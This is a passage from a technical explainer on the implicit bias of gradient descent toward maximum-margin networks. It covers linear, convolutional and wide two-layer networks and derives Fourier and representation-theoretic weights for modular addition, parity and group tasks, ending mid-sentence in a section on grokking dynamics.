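The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. It preserves the L2 norm and turns convolution into multiplication, one frequency at a time. If $\hat\beta_d$ is the Fourier coefficient of the whole predictor at frequency $d$, it is simply the product of the $L$ layers' coefficients at that frequency. A convolutional network is therefore a diagonal network in the frequency domain, and its cost is

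$$C(\beta)=L\sum_d|\hat\beta_d|^{2/L}.$$

With two layers, this is twice the sum of the absolute Fourier coefficients, so the limit favours predictors that use few frequencies. Their weights, plotted along the signal, look like a few waves that span its whole length. More layers strengthen the preference. Spreading a predictor of fixed L2 norm evenly over 16 frequencies instead of one makes no difference to the cost in a one-layer model, but multiplies it by 4 with two layers and by 8 with four. (The Fourier weights that networks learn for modular addition, the subject of the next section, arise without convolutions.)

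The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights and the gradients with respect to $\beta$ converge in direction, and that the phases of $\beta$'s Fourier components converge. For two layers, the problem over functions is convex, so the limit is an optimal solution. For more layers, the problem is not convex, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that the limit satisfies first-order optimality conditions. They expect a related bias in practical networks, but note that filters there are much narrower than the input, which can change the result.

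Diagonal networks show how training comes to favour sparsity, and how the starting weights can delay it. When a coefficient is the product of two equal weights, the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other, so the coefficient grows at a rate proportional to its own size. On the example (1,2), the second coefficient's proportional growth rate is twice the first's, so the ratio of the second to the first keeps increasing.

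If all four weights start at 0.01, gradient flow reaches a margin of 10 at $\beta=(0.02,\,4.99)$, close to the sparse prediction. If they all start at 1, it reaches the same margin at $\beta=(2,4)$, which happens to be the direction predicted for a fully connected network. Both runs have the same limit, but to become as sparse as the first, the second would need a margin of 100,000 and hence a loss of $e^{-100{,}000}$, which no feasible run reaches.

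*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar comparison across architectures. On classification tasks with initial scales of 0.01, 0.5 and 1, fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks start with the same linear coefficients but follow different paths. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) treats such linear results as a first step toward nonlinear networks.

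### Very wide two-layer networks

The same calculation works for ReLU neurons. Write each neuron as $c_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x)$, where $u_j$ has length one. The squared norm of the weights is smallest when each neuron's input and output weights both have norm $\sqrt{|c_j|}$, which gives a total of $2\sum_j|c_j|$ for the network. Minimising this total over all ways of representing a function, with any number of neurons, gives the function's variation norm up to a constant factor.

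The variation norm penalises neurons in the same way that the diagonal network penalises coordinates, so it favours functions built from few distinct neurons. The margin problem always has a solution with at most as many distinct neurons as training examples. A trained network may still contain many parallel copies of each neuron, since these do not increase the norm.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, compared three ways of training such a network:

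- Training only the output weights leaves the neurons as random, fixed features. The penalty is then the sum of squared coefficients, and the limit is a support vector machine with a kernel, which spreads its coefficients over many neurons.
- Training only the size of each neuron, so that its contribution is a squared number $r_j^2$ times a fixed feature, leads to the sum of absolute coefficients over the available neurons. In high dimensions this can require exponentially many neurons, since none of them can turn.
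- Training all the weights leads to the variation norm over every possible neuron.

The variation norm allows single ReLU neurons, while the kernel norm allows only smoother functions (Wang, 2026). Wang's paper, *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, applies the theory to choosing medical treatments.

Chizat and Bach prove that when all the weights are trained, the limit has the largest margin over the whole function space, provided the network is infinitely wide and its initial neurons point in every direction. In outline, suppose that training settled on neurons that were not the best ones. Some other direction would then raise the margin more for the same weight norm, and a few neurons would already point that way. Each neuron grows in proportion to its size and its usefulness, so those few would grow exponentially faster than the rest, and training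 could not have settled there. This argument does not apply to the two-neuron counterexample in the previous section, which has no neuron in the useful directions. A wide network fails in the same way if all its neurons start out identical, since they remain identical.

The theorem requires a smooth activation, such as squared ReLU, and assumes that the distribution of neurons converges, which nobody had proved. For ordinary ReLU, Chizat and Bach give only a partial result, under an assumption they consider too strong. They give no convergence rate in width or training time. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, report that a later extension to finite networks requires a width exponential in the input dimension.

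Chizat and Bach tested the prediction with 1,000 ReLU neurons. The first two input coordinates formed nine round clusters on a three-by-three grid, each with a random label, and the remaining coordinates were noise. They varied the number of training examples with the number of coordinates fixed at 15, and varied the number of coordinates with the number of examples fixed at 256. Averaged over 20 runs, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer. In two dimensions, training both layers produced boundaries made of straight segments with corners, while training only the output layer produced smooth curves, as predicted.

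Their error bound offers an explanation. It includes the ratio of the inputs' size to the gap between the classes, raised to an exponent. For the variation norm, the exponent depends only on the two informative coordinates and is about 2.5, but for the kernel norm it depends on all 15 coordinates and is about 9. However, the bound is too loose to predict actual errors. Its main term for the variation norm, without an unspecified constant, is about 59 at 256 examples, and a useful bound must be below 1.

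The scale of the starting weights also affects the path of training. When the weights started with a standard deviation of 40 and the initial step size was small, the network first approached a different kernel classifier and only later the variation-norm solution. Large weights need to change only slightly, relative to their size, to fit the data, so at first the features barely move and the network behaves like a linear model in its weight changes. Stopping the run early would therefore have given a different classifier from the one the theorem predicts in the limit.

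### Leaky ReLU and linear boundaries

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. Lyu and colleagues trained two-layer leaky-ReLU networks without biases on data that a linear classifier can separate. They also assumed symmetry: whenever $x$ is in the training set, so is $-x$, with the opposite label. Under these conditions, every network with the largest normalised margin computes a linear function. If $w^*$ is the support vector machine's direction, scaled to length one, then weights of norm one give

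$$f(x)=\frac{1+\alpha}{4}\,w^*\cdot x.$$

Two neurons are enough. Their input weights are $w^*/2$ and $-w^*/2$, and their output weights are ½ and −½. (The theorem on two-neuron training prints a factor of ¼ in place of ½, which would give weights of norm ½.)

To see why, we can replace each neuron with two, one with the original weights and one with all their signs reversed, and divide all the weights by $\sqrt2$ to keep the norm the same. The new output is $\tfrac12(f(x)-f(-x))$. Its margin on $x$ is the average of the old margins on $x$ and $-x$, so the smallest margin can't fall. Because $\phi(z)-\phi(-z)=(1+\alpha)z$ for a leaky ReLU $\phi$, the new network is linear.

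Gradient flow reaches this solution if it starts from small enough random weights. At first all outputs are close to zero, so the neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron turns either toward the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, or directly away from it. The part of its weights along this average grows exponentially, while the perpendicular part stays roughly constant. Reducing the starting weights by a factor of 100 therefore makes the neurons about 100 times better aligned by the time they reach a given size. From then on, the network behaves like two neurons, which converge to the solution above.

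Width matters only because both kinds of neuron must be present. With $m$ neurons, the probability of having both is $1-2^{-(m-1)}$, which is 50% for two neurons and 99.8% for ten. The theorem guarantees that a small enough starting scale exists but doesn't give its value.

High-dimensional data lead to linear boundaries without any symmetry. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) proves that gradient flow then reaches the unique global maximum of the margin, with a linear decision boundary and hidden weights of low rank. In high dimensions, random inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another, and the exactly orthogonal case follows from the KKT conditions of the previous section. Taking the inner product of the stationarity equation with training example $x_k$ removes every other example and leaves

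$$w_j\cdot x_k=v_j\,\lambda_k\,y_k\,s_{kj}\,\|x_k\|^2.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_k$ must be positive, since otherwise every neuron would output zero on $x_k$. The slope $s_{kj}$ is at least $\alpha$. Every neuron with a positive output weight therefore has a positive input on examples labelled +1 and a negative input on the rest. All such neurons point in one direction $p$, and those with negative output weights all point in another direction $q$. The network computes $A\,\phi(p\cdot x)-B\,\phi(q\cdot x)$ with positive $A$ and $B$. Since $\phi$ is strictly increasing, the output is positive exactly when $(Ap-Bq)\cdot x>0$, so the decision boundary is linear, although the function itself may be nonlinear.

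The argument fails for ordinary ReLU, whose slope can be zero. The 2022 paper conjectures that the boundary may then be nonlinear. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Phuong and Lampert for ReLU networks. It applies to data so cleanly separated that any training input, used as the weight vector, classifies all the others. Training from small weights then leads to the maximum margin at any width, but the classifier is piecewise linear rather than linear.

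### When a simple boundary is a fault

Lyu and colleagues show that a leaky-ReLU network's bias toward linear boundaries can keep it from reaching the maximum margin. Adding three points, all labelled +1, to any linearly separable dataset can make the network converge to a linear boundary with a smaller margin. One point lies far along $w^*$. The other two are far apart and barely on the correct side of the boundary, at $\varepsilon w^*+Kw_\perp$ and $\varepsilon w^*-Kw_\perp$, where $w_\perp$ is perpendicular to $w^*$, $\varepsilon$ is small and $K$ is large.

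The distant point dominates the average at the start, so the neurons turn toward $w^*$. They keep this direction as training continues, which gives the two difficult points a normalised margin of only $\varepsilon/2$. Neurons that pointed toward the two points separately could use the large distance $K$. Lyu and colleagues used the early phase to prove that training reaches the best solution for symmetric data, but here it leads to a worse one.

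A classifier with the largest possible margin can still do no better than chance on new examples. In the synthetic data of Wei and colleagues, the label depends on which of the first two coordinates is nonzero, regardless of its sign, and the other coordinates are noise. If the noise is symmetric around zero, every linear classifier without an intercept is right only half the time on new examples. But with enough noise coordinates, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, and a linear classifier can separate them by memorising the noise. A leaky-ReLU network trained to its limit would then have the maximum margin and a test accuracy of 50%.

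## Weights predicted for modular addition, parity and group operations

Morwani and colleagues derived the largest possible margin in closed form for addition modulo a prime number, parity and the composition of group elements. They also showed what every neuron must look like in a network that reaches this margin. Their results make it possible to compare a trained network's margin with the maximum, which is unknown for most networks.

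### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo $p$ keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. On a clock, where $p=12$, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In the classification task, the input is a pair of numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$, and the network must choose among $p$ classes, one for each possible answer $c$.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer solves this task for $p=113$. The transformer converts each number $a$ into the sine and cosine of the angle $2\pi ka/p$, for five frequencies $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). It then combines the two inputs so that the logit of class $c$ is close to a weighted sum of the terms

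$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the correct answer and is smaller for every other $c$. The five cosines peak together only at the correct answer, so their sum separates it more clearly than one cosine could. This formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

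The task doesn't require this method, since a large enough network could simply store the answer to each of the $p^2$ pairs. Morwani and colleagues asked why training prefers the waves, and studied the question in a simpler network with one hidden layer, no biases and a squared activation. Neuron $i$ has three lists of $p$ weights, $u_i$, $v_i$ and $w_i$, and the logit of class $c$ is

$$f(a,b)_c=\sum_i\big(u_i(a)+v_i(b)\big)^2\,w_i(c).$$

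This network is homogeneous of order 3. It has something in common with the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, who found that most of its neurons are close to second-degree polynomials in sines and cosines of a single frequency. The norm is the L(2,3) norm, whose cube is the sum of the neurons' cubed L2 norms. Morwani and colleagues use maximum-margin networks as a stand-in for trained ones because of Wei and colleagues' theorem on small weight penalties.

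### Proving that a network has the largest margin

The KKT conditions don't establish that a network has the largest margin, so Morwani and colleagues pair the network $\theta^*$ with a probability distribution $q^*$ over the training examples, chosen so that each is optimal against the other:

- The distribution puts weight only on examples where $\theta^*$ has its smallest margin.
- Among all weights of norm one, $\theta^*$ has the largest average margin on examples drawn from $q^*$.

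If such a pair exists, then every $\theta$ of norm one satisfies

$$\min_n m_n(\theta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[m(\theta)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[m(\theta^*)]\;=\;\min_n m_n(\theta^*),$$

so no network has a larger margin than $\theta^*$.

In the two-example linear problem from the first section, the distribution gives the inputs (2,0) and (0,1) probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5. The average margin of $w$ is then $0.4w_1+0.8w_2$. Among weights of length one, this is largest in the direction (1,2), where it equals the maximum margin of 0.894. The probabilities have the same ratio as the KKT multipliers, 1/4 and 1. In a deep network, a distribution and weights that match in this way may not exist. Modular addition is symmetric enough that the uniform distribution over all $p^2$ input pairs works.

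Averaging is useful because the average margin can be a sum of contributions from individual neurons. With only two classes, a neuron of norm $r_i$ contributes $r_i^3$ times as much as the same neuron scaled to norm one. If the best neuron of norm one contributes $\gamma$, the network's average margin is at most $\gamma\sum_i r_i^3$, which is $\gamma$ when the L(2,3) norm is one. A network reaches this bound exactly when each of its active neurons would contribute $\gamma$ if scaled to norm one, however the norm is divided among them. One can therefore find the best single neurons first, then combine them in proportions that give every example the same margin.

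The L(2,3) norm is used because it allows neurons to be mixed freely. With the L2 norm, $\sum_i r_i^2$ is fixed, and $\sum_i r_i^3$ is largest when a single neuron has all the weight. A single neuron cannot solve the task, so this method of proof fails. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) calls L(2,3) the "natural" norm for squared activations, as L2 is for ReLU.

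With more than two classes, the margin subtracts the largest wrong logit, and a maximum doesn't split into contributions from neurons. Morwani and colleagues replace this maximum with a weighted average of the wrong logits, which gives the class-weighted margin. In the earlier example with logits of 3.1 for cat, 2.4 for dog and −1.0 for ship, the margin is 3.1 − 2.4 = 0.7. With equal weights on dog and ship, the average wrong logit is also 0.7, so the class-weighted margin is 3.1 − 0.7 = 2.4. The class-weighted margin is never smaller than the true one. The proof still works if the two are equal for $\theta^*$, which requires all wrong classes with positive weight to tie for the largest wrong logit.

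The same inequalities imply that any other network that reaches the maximum contains only best neurons, and that every example with positive probability under $q^*$ lies on its margin.

### Why each neuron uses one frequency

It remains to find the best single neuron. Draw $a$ and $b$ at random and give all $p-1$ wrong answers equal weight. Adding a constant to $w$ raises all the logits equally, so it increases the norm without helping, and the best $w$ sums to zero. The neuron's average class-weighted margin is then

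$$\frac{p}{p-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\Big[\big(u(a)+v(b)\big)^2\,w(a+b)\Big].$$

Expanding the square gives three terms. The term $u(a)^2w(a+b)$ averages to zero because for any fixed $a$ the sum $a+b$ takes every value equally often and $w$ sums to zero. The term $v(b)^2w(a+b)$ averages to zero for the same reason, which leaves $2u(a)v(b)w(a+b)$.

Now write each list of weights as a sum of waves. Let $\hat u(j)$ be the Fourier coefficient of $u$ at frequency $j$, with size $|\hat u(j)|$ and phase $\varphi_u(j)$, and similarly for $v$ and $w$. Let $P_j$ be the product of the three sizes at frequency $j$, and let $\delta_j=\varphi_u(j)+\varphi_v(j)-\varphi_w(j)$. Products of waves with different frequencies average to zero, so the average margin becomes a sum over the frequencies $j$ from 1 to $(p-1)/2$:

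$$\frac{4}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_j P_j\cos\delta_j.$$

Changing the phases doesn't change the norm, so the best neuron has $\delta_j=0$, which makes the cosine 1. Let $z_j$ be the sum of the squares of the three sizes at frequency $j$. For a neuron of norm one whose weights have no constant part, the $z_j$ for the frequencies in the sum above add up to $p/2$. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, $P_j$ is at most $(z_j/3)^{3/2}$, with equality when the three sizes are equal. The problem is therefore to divide the total $p/2$ among the frequencies so that $\sum_j z_j^{3/2}$ is as large as possible.

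Because the exponent 3/2 is above 1, the best neuron has all its squared norm on one frequency. Dividing the squared norm equally between two frequencies gives $2\times(1/2)^{3/2}$, or 71%, of the value for a single frequency, and dividing it equally among 35 gives only 17%. The exponent is above 1 because the output is cubic in the weights, while the squared norm is quadratic.

### The largest margin and a network that reaches it

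Morwani and colleagues' Theorem 7 applies to networks with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, trained on all $p^2$ pairs. The largest L(2,3)-normalised margin is

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}.$$

In any network that reaches it, each active neuron has a single frequency $\zeta$ between 1 and $(p-1)/2$, and its weights are cosine waves of equal height:

$$u(a)=\lambda\cos\!\Big(\varphi_u+\frac{2\pi\zeta a}{p}\Big),\quad v(b)=\lambda\cos\!\Big(\varphi_v+\frac{2\pi\zeta b}{p}\Big),\quad w(c)=\lambda\cos\!\Big(\varphi_w+\frac{2\pi\zeta c}{p}\Big),$$

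with $\varphi_u+\varphi_v=\varphi_w$. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

A single such neuron is useless as a classifier. Its squared input can only scale $w$, so it prefers the same answer for every pair. The proof combines eight neurons per frequency to produce $\cos(2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)/p)$. This cosine expands into four products of three sines or cosines, one each in $a$, $b$ and $c$, and two squared neurons can compute each product because

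$$(x+y)^2z-(x-y)^2z=4xyz.$$

There are $(p-1)/2$ frequencies, so the network has $4(p-1)$ neurons. Adding the cosines of all the frequencies gives $(p-1)/2$ for the correct answer and $-1/2$ for every wrong one. The paper gives 0 for the wrong answers, which doesn't affect the argument. All the wrong answers tie and all the pairs have the same margin, so the network and the uniform distribution are optimal against each other.

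For $p=71$ there are 35 frequencies and 280 neurons. If every wave has height 1, each neuron has a squared norm of $3\times71/2=106.5$, and the cubed norms sum to $280\times106.5^{3/2}\approx307{,}700$. The margin is $4\times71/2=142$. Dividing 142 by 307,700 gives a normalised margin of 0.00046, the value in the theorem.

A maximum-margin network must use every frequency. All input pairs $(a,b)$ lie on its margin, and for each pair all wrong answers have the same logit. The logit for answer $c$ must therefore be a function of $a$ and $b$ alone, plus a constant when $c=a+b$. This added constant forms a single spike at the correct answer, which contains all frequencies in equal amounts. Each neuron can supply only its own frequency, so the network needs neurons at every frequency. Each frequency also has an equal share of the sum of cubed norms, although the number of neurons per frequency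 can vary.

### Waves compared with a lookup table

A network with squared activations can solve the task without waves. Morwani and colleagues describe one that memorises the answer to each pair with two neurons. For the pair $(a_0,b_0)$, both neurons have $u=1$ at $a_0$. One has $v=1$ at $b_0$ and $w=1/4$ at the correct answer, and the other has $v=-1$ and $w=-1/4$ in the same positions. All their other weights are zero. On the input $(a_0,b_0)$, the two neurons together add $(1+1)^2/4-0=1$ to the correct logit. If only one of the two numbers matches, they add $1/4-1/4=0$. The full network therefore has a margin of 1 on every pair and uses $2p^2$ neurons.

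For a fair comparison, one should first shrink $u$ and $v$ and enlarge $w$ until the neuron has the smallest norm for the same output. This happens when each has one nonzero entry of the same size $t$. The output requires $t^3=1/4$, so the neuron's cubed norm is

$$(3t^2)^{3/2}=3\sqrt3\,t^3=\frac{3\sqrt3}{4}\approx1.30.$$

Multiplying by the number of neurons, $2p^2$, gives $3\sqrt3\,p^2/2$, so the normalised margin is $2/(3\sqrt3\,p^2)$. For $p=71$ this is 0.000076, about one sixth of the Fourier network's margin.

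| Network for $p=71$ | Neurons | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 frequencies | 280 | 0.00046 |
| Memorising, rebalanced | 10,082 | 0.000076 |
| Memorising, as first described | 10,082 | 0.000033 |
| A single frequency | 8 | 0.0000018 |

The sum over frequencies explains the factor of six. A list with a single nonzero entry contains all frequencies in equal amounts, so a memorising neuron divides its norm among 35 frequencies, although its phases already match. This division accounts for a factor of $\sqrt{35}\approx5.9$, and the constant part of the neuron's weights accounts for another 2%. The advantage of the waves grows roughly like $\sqrt{p/2}$. It depends little on the number of neurons, because splitting a neuron into copies doesn't change the L(2,3) norm.

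The last row of the table shows that a network with Fourier weights can still have a small margin. Eight neurons at one frequency classify all 5,041 pairs correctly, but the cosine for the correct answer exceeds that for the closest wrong answer by only 0.004. The lookup table's margin is more than 40 times as large.

A squared network for $p=113$ could use only the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, in equal shares and with eight neurons each. Its L(2,3) margin would be 48% of the maximum, which requires all 56 frequencies. With the cube of the ordinary L2 norm as the divisor instead, the five-frequency network has a margin 1.6 times that of the corresponding 56-frequency network. The prediction that every frequency appears therefore depends on the unusual L(2,3) norm.

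The margin calculation may be relevant to why different architectures use different numbers of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier results in which fully connected networks with one hidden layer used $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ frequencies for addition modulo $n$, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. But the transformer that used five frequencies differs from the squared network in architecture, optimiser and training data, so the calculation can't explain that number.

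A lookup table's normalised margin grows as the training set shrinks. If the training set contains 30% of the pairs, a lookup table for those pairs has a normalised margin of 0.00025 at $p=71$, more than half that of the Fourier network. With less than about one sixth of the pairs, the lookup table has the larger margin. Theorem 7 doesn't cover these partial training sets, and some other network might have a larger margin than either.

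### The trained networks

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 71 for 40,000 steps of gradient descent. They doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, to compensate for the shrinking gradient. One network used squared activations and an L(2,3) penalty of 0.0001, and another used ReLU and an L2 penalty of the same size.

In a neuron with random weights, the strongest frequency would hold about 0.12 of the Fourier power of $u$. After training, this share was almost exactly 1 for every neuron in the squared network, as the theorem predicts for a network with the maximum normalised margin, and around 0.9 in the ReLU network. Both networks used all 35 frequencies, with roughly equal numbers of neurons at each. The normalised margin of the squared network approached 0.00046.

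The theorem doesn't cover ReLU. A 0.9 share of power at the main frequency still means the weights are close to periodic, though even a square wave has a share of 81%. Edelman and colleagues suspect that the kink in ReLU keeps these weights from being pure cosines.

The squared network is one of the few cases where training has been shown to come close to the largest margin. Theorem 7 describes only the end point and does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches it. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), such networks learn their frequencies one at a time during training.

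In this task, a maximum-margin network is the global minimiser of the regularised loss for any L(2,3) penalty weak enough to leave the weights above zero. The penalty doesn't have to be small, unlike in the earlier example of directions A and B. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the gaps between the correct logit and the wrong ones, and it treats all the wrong answers alike, so for a given average gap it is lowest when all the gaps are equal. The average gap is at most $\gamma^*\|\theta\|^3$, and the maximum-margin networks reach this bound with equal gaps, so they have the lowest loss at every norm.

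The penalty in the experiment may have been fairly strong. Edelman and colleagues write the L(2,3) norm as the sum of cubed neuron norms, without the cube root. If the penalty was 0.0001 times this sum, the best network gives the wrong answers a total probability of $0.0001/\gamma^*\approx0.22$ and the correct answer only 0.78, although its normalised margin is still the largest possible. The lookup table would be worse than setting all the weights to zero, because its normalised margin is below 0.0001.

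However, the network in the experiment could not have learned this lookup table instead of waves, because the table needs 10,082 neurons and the network had 500. The training set also contained every input pair, so any network that fits it is correct on every input. The result therefore explains which of many correct algorithms the network learns, but not why a network trained on some of the pairs should be correct on the rest.

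### Parity

In the parity task, the input is a list of $n$ bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ bits matter. Morwani and colleagues study neurons of the form $(u\cdot x)^kw$, where $w$ holds one output weight for each of the two classes.

In such a network with two relevant bits, the neuron $(x_1+x_2)^2$ is active when the bits are equal and pushes the output toward +1, while $(x_1-x_2)^2$ is active when they differ and pushes it toward −1. With $k$ relevant bits, $2^{k-1}$ neurons suffice, one for each pattern of relative signs.

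The uniform distribution again serves as $q^*$. Expanding $(u\cdot x)^k$ gives many products of bits, but only the product of all the relevant bits agrees with the label more often than chance. The rest average to zero. A neuron's average margin is therefore

$$\sqrt2\,k!\,\beta\prod_{i\in S}u_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of relevant bits and $\beta$ measures how strongly the neuron favours one class over the other. Weights on irrelevant bits add to the norm and contribute nothing, so the best neuron sets them to zero. For a fixed norm, a product is largest when its factors have equal size, so all the weights on relevant bits have the same absolute value, which is also the norm of $w$. The largest L(2,k+1) margin is

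$$\gamma^*=k!\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{(k+1)^{k+1}}}.$$

It doesn't depend on the number of irrelevant bits. For four relevant bits it is 0.61.

Morwani and colleagues tested this case on ten-bit inputs, with 40 neurons, a penalty of 0.001 and 30,000 training steps. The margin approached the predicted value, and the neurons with the largest norms had the predicted weights. This is a small instance of a problem known to be hard to learn, as *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* points out. The theorem shows that the maximum-margin weights identify the relevant bits, but it doesn't bound how long gradient descent takes to find them.

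### Group operations

Addition modulo $p$ is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. Another is $S_5$, the set of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. Order matters in $S_5$, so $ab$ and $ba$ can differ. The network receives $a$ and $b$ and must output $ab$.

For general groups, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix $R(g)$ to each group element $g$ such that $R(ab)=R(a)R(b)$, and it is irreducible if no change of coordinates breaks it into smaller blocks. For addition modulo $p$, the matrix for $a$ can be a rotation by the angle $2\pi ka/p$, which gives one representation for each frequency $k$.

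Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the Fourier algorithm to groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They found networks whose logit for class $c$ is proportional to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $R(a)R(b)R(c)^{-1}$. The trace is largest when $c=ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix.

For the squared network, Morwani and colleagues prove the counterpart of Theorem 7 for groups whose irreducible representations are all real. Each neuron's weights come from a single representation, and every representation except the trivial one, which maps all elements to 1, appears in some neuron. If $|G|$ is the number of elements and $d_R$ the number of rows of the matrices in representation $R$, the largest L(2,3) margin is

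$$\gamma^*=\frac{2}{3\sqrt{3|G|}}\;\frac{1}{\sum_R d_R^{5/2}},$$

where the sum leaves out the trivial representation. For $S_5$, whose other representations have 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 rows, this is 0.00013. A rebalanced lookup table has a margin of 0.000027, lower by a factor of five.

The theorem needs a further condition, because equal weights on all the wrong answers no longer work. With equal weights, a neuron's best average margin would be proportional to $1/\sqrt{d_R}$, so the best neurons would all use the smallest representation. For $S_5$ this has a single row and records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, which cannot distinguish 120 answers. The proof therefore needs unequal weights that make all the representations equally good, and none of these weights may be negative. This holds if

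$$\sum_R d_R^{3/2}\,\chi_R(g)<0$$

for every element $g$ other than the identity, where $\chi_R(g)$ is the trace of $R(g)$ and the sum again leaves out the trivial representation.

Symmetric groups meet this condition only up to $S_5$, which barely does. For permutations that cycle all five objects, the sum is $1-8-8+14.7=-0.3$. For other groups, Morwani and colleagues describe a weaker result under further conditions. Each neuron still uses one representation, but the network may use only some of the representations. Some kinds of wrong answer then have lower logits than others.

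The network for $S_5$ had 2,000 neurons, more than the 1,190 that the theorem requires, and was trained for 75,000 steps on random batches of 1,000 pairs with a penalty of 0.00001. Each neuron's power was initially spread across the representations, but by the end of training nearly all of it was in one. Larger representations occupied more neurons, as in the network constructed for the proof, and the margin approached the predicted value. Experiments on $S_3$ and $S_4$ gave similar results.

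### Sums of several numbers

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* extends Theorem 7 from two numbers to $k$. The activation becomes the $k$th power and the norm L(2,k+1), to match a network of order $k+1$. The largest margin is

$$\gamma^*=\frac{2\,k!}{p-1}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{p^{k-1}\,(2k+2)^{k+1}}},$$

which reduces to Morwani and colleagues' value for $k=2$. Each neuron again has one frequency, its input phases add up to its output phase, and every frequency appears.

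More inputs strengthen the preference for a single frequency. With $k$ inputs, dividing a neuron's norm equally among $F$ frequencies reduces its average margin by a factor of $F^{(k-1)/2}$. For addition modulo 47, which has 23 frequencies, dividing the norm among all of them reduces the margin by a factor of 4.8 with two inputs and 110 with four.

The construction also needs many more neurons. Using $k$th powers to multiply $k$ inputs takes $2^{k-1}$ neurons per product, and the cosine of a sum of $k$ angles and an output expands into $2^k$ products, so the total is $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$. The paper notes that fewer neurons might be enough.

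The network in the paper's main experiment had exactly this width, 2,944 neurons for four numbers modulo 47, and was trained on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. Nearly all of each neuron's power was at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because it assumes that every input is in the training set, but the same weights appeared anyway. The paper reports similar weights for three and five numbers. In a one-layer transformer with 160 attention heads, trained on four numbers modulo 31, the matrices that determine the attention scores formed two-dimensional cosine waves.

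The exponential width comes from building products out of powers. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* gives a construction with sine activations that needs only $2p$ neurons for any number of inputs, or 94 for $p=47$. The first layer adds the angles of all the inputs, and the activation takes the sine or cosine of the total. The network's correct logit exceeds every other by $p$. However, a sine network isn't homogeneous, because doubling the first-layer weights changes the frequency of the waves and not their height, so dividing by a power of the norm doesn't make this margin comparable with those above.

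## Whether the margin explains when and why Fourier weights form

Theorem 7 leaves open how and when training reaches the maximum-margin weights. The timing became a puzzle because of grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues first reported in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks. When some pairs are held out of training, the network soon classifies all the training pairs correctly but nearly all the held-out pairs incorrectly. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rises sharply, often to nearly 100%.

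One explanation is that this rise is a late move toward the maximum margin. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead trace the Fourier weights to early training, when the weights are still small.

### A late move toward the maximum margin

As in Chizat and Bach's runs, a network that starts with large weights at first behaves like a kernel method. Weight decay at rate $\lambda$ then shrinks the starting weights. If they had scale $\alpha$, what remains of them at time $t$ is proportional to $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$, which falls to order 1 after a time of $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$. Halving $\lambda$ or squaring $\alpha$ doubles this time. According to Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (*Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, 2026), Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved in 2023 that the network switches from a kernel predictor to a maximum-margin one after a time of this order.

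Mohamadi, Li and colleagues studied modular addition in 2024. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* summarises their analysis as describing an initial kernel regime followed by feature learning.

This account explains why grokking depends on weight decay and on the size of the starting weights. It is less clear that the margin explains the accuracy, although the two rose together in the wide networks of *Provable Benefits*. The paper also proves an error bound of order $p/\sqrt n$ for sine networks with a large normalised margin and $n$ training examples. But for sums of two numbers there are only $p^2$ possible inputs, and the bound stays at 1 or above until $n$ exceeds that number. The bound can therefore be informative only for longer sums.

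### Frequencies compete while the weights are small

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, used AdamW to train a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, with all pairs of numbers in the training set. Each neuron ended with a single frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared across the network. The network applies the same input weights to both numbers, so Theorem 7's condition on the phases becomes $\psi=2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the phase of a neuron's input wave and $\psi$ is the phase of its output wave. The trained neurons closely satisfied this condition.

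To explain how this happens, He and colleagues analysed squared activations and small starting weights. At the start, each neuron contains waves of every frequency. For one frequency, let $\alpha$ be the height of the input wave, $\beta$ the height of the output wave and $\delta=2\varphi-\psi$ the misalignment of their phases. Under gradient flow,

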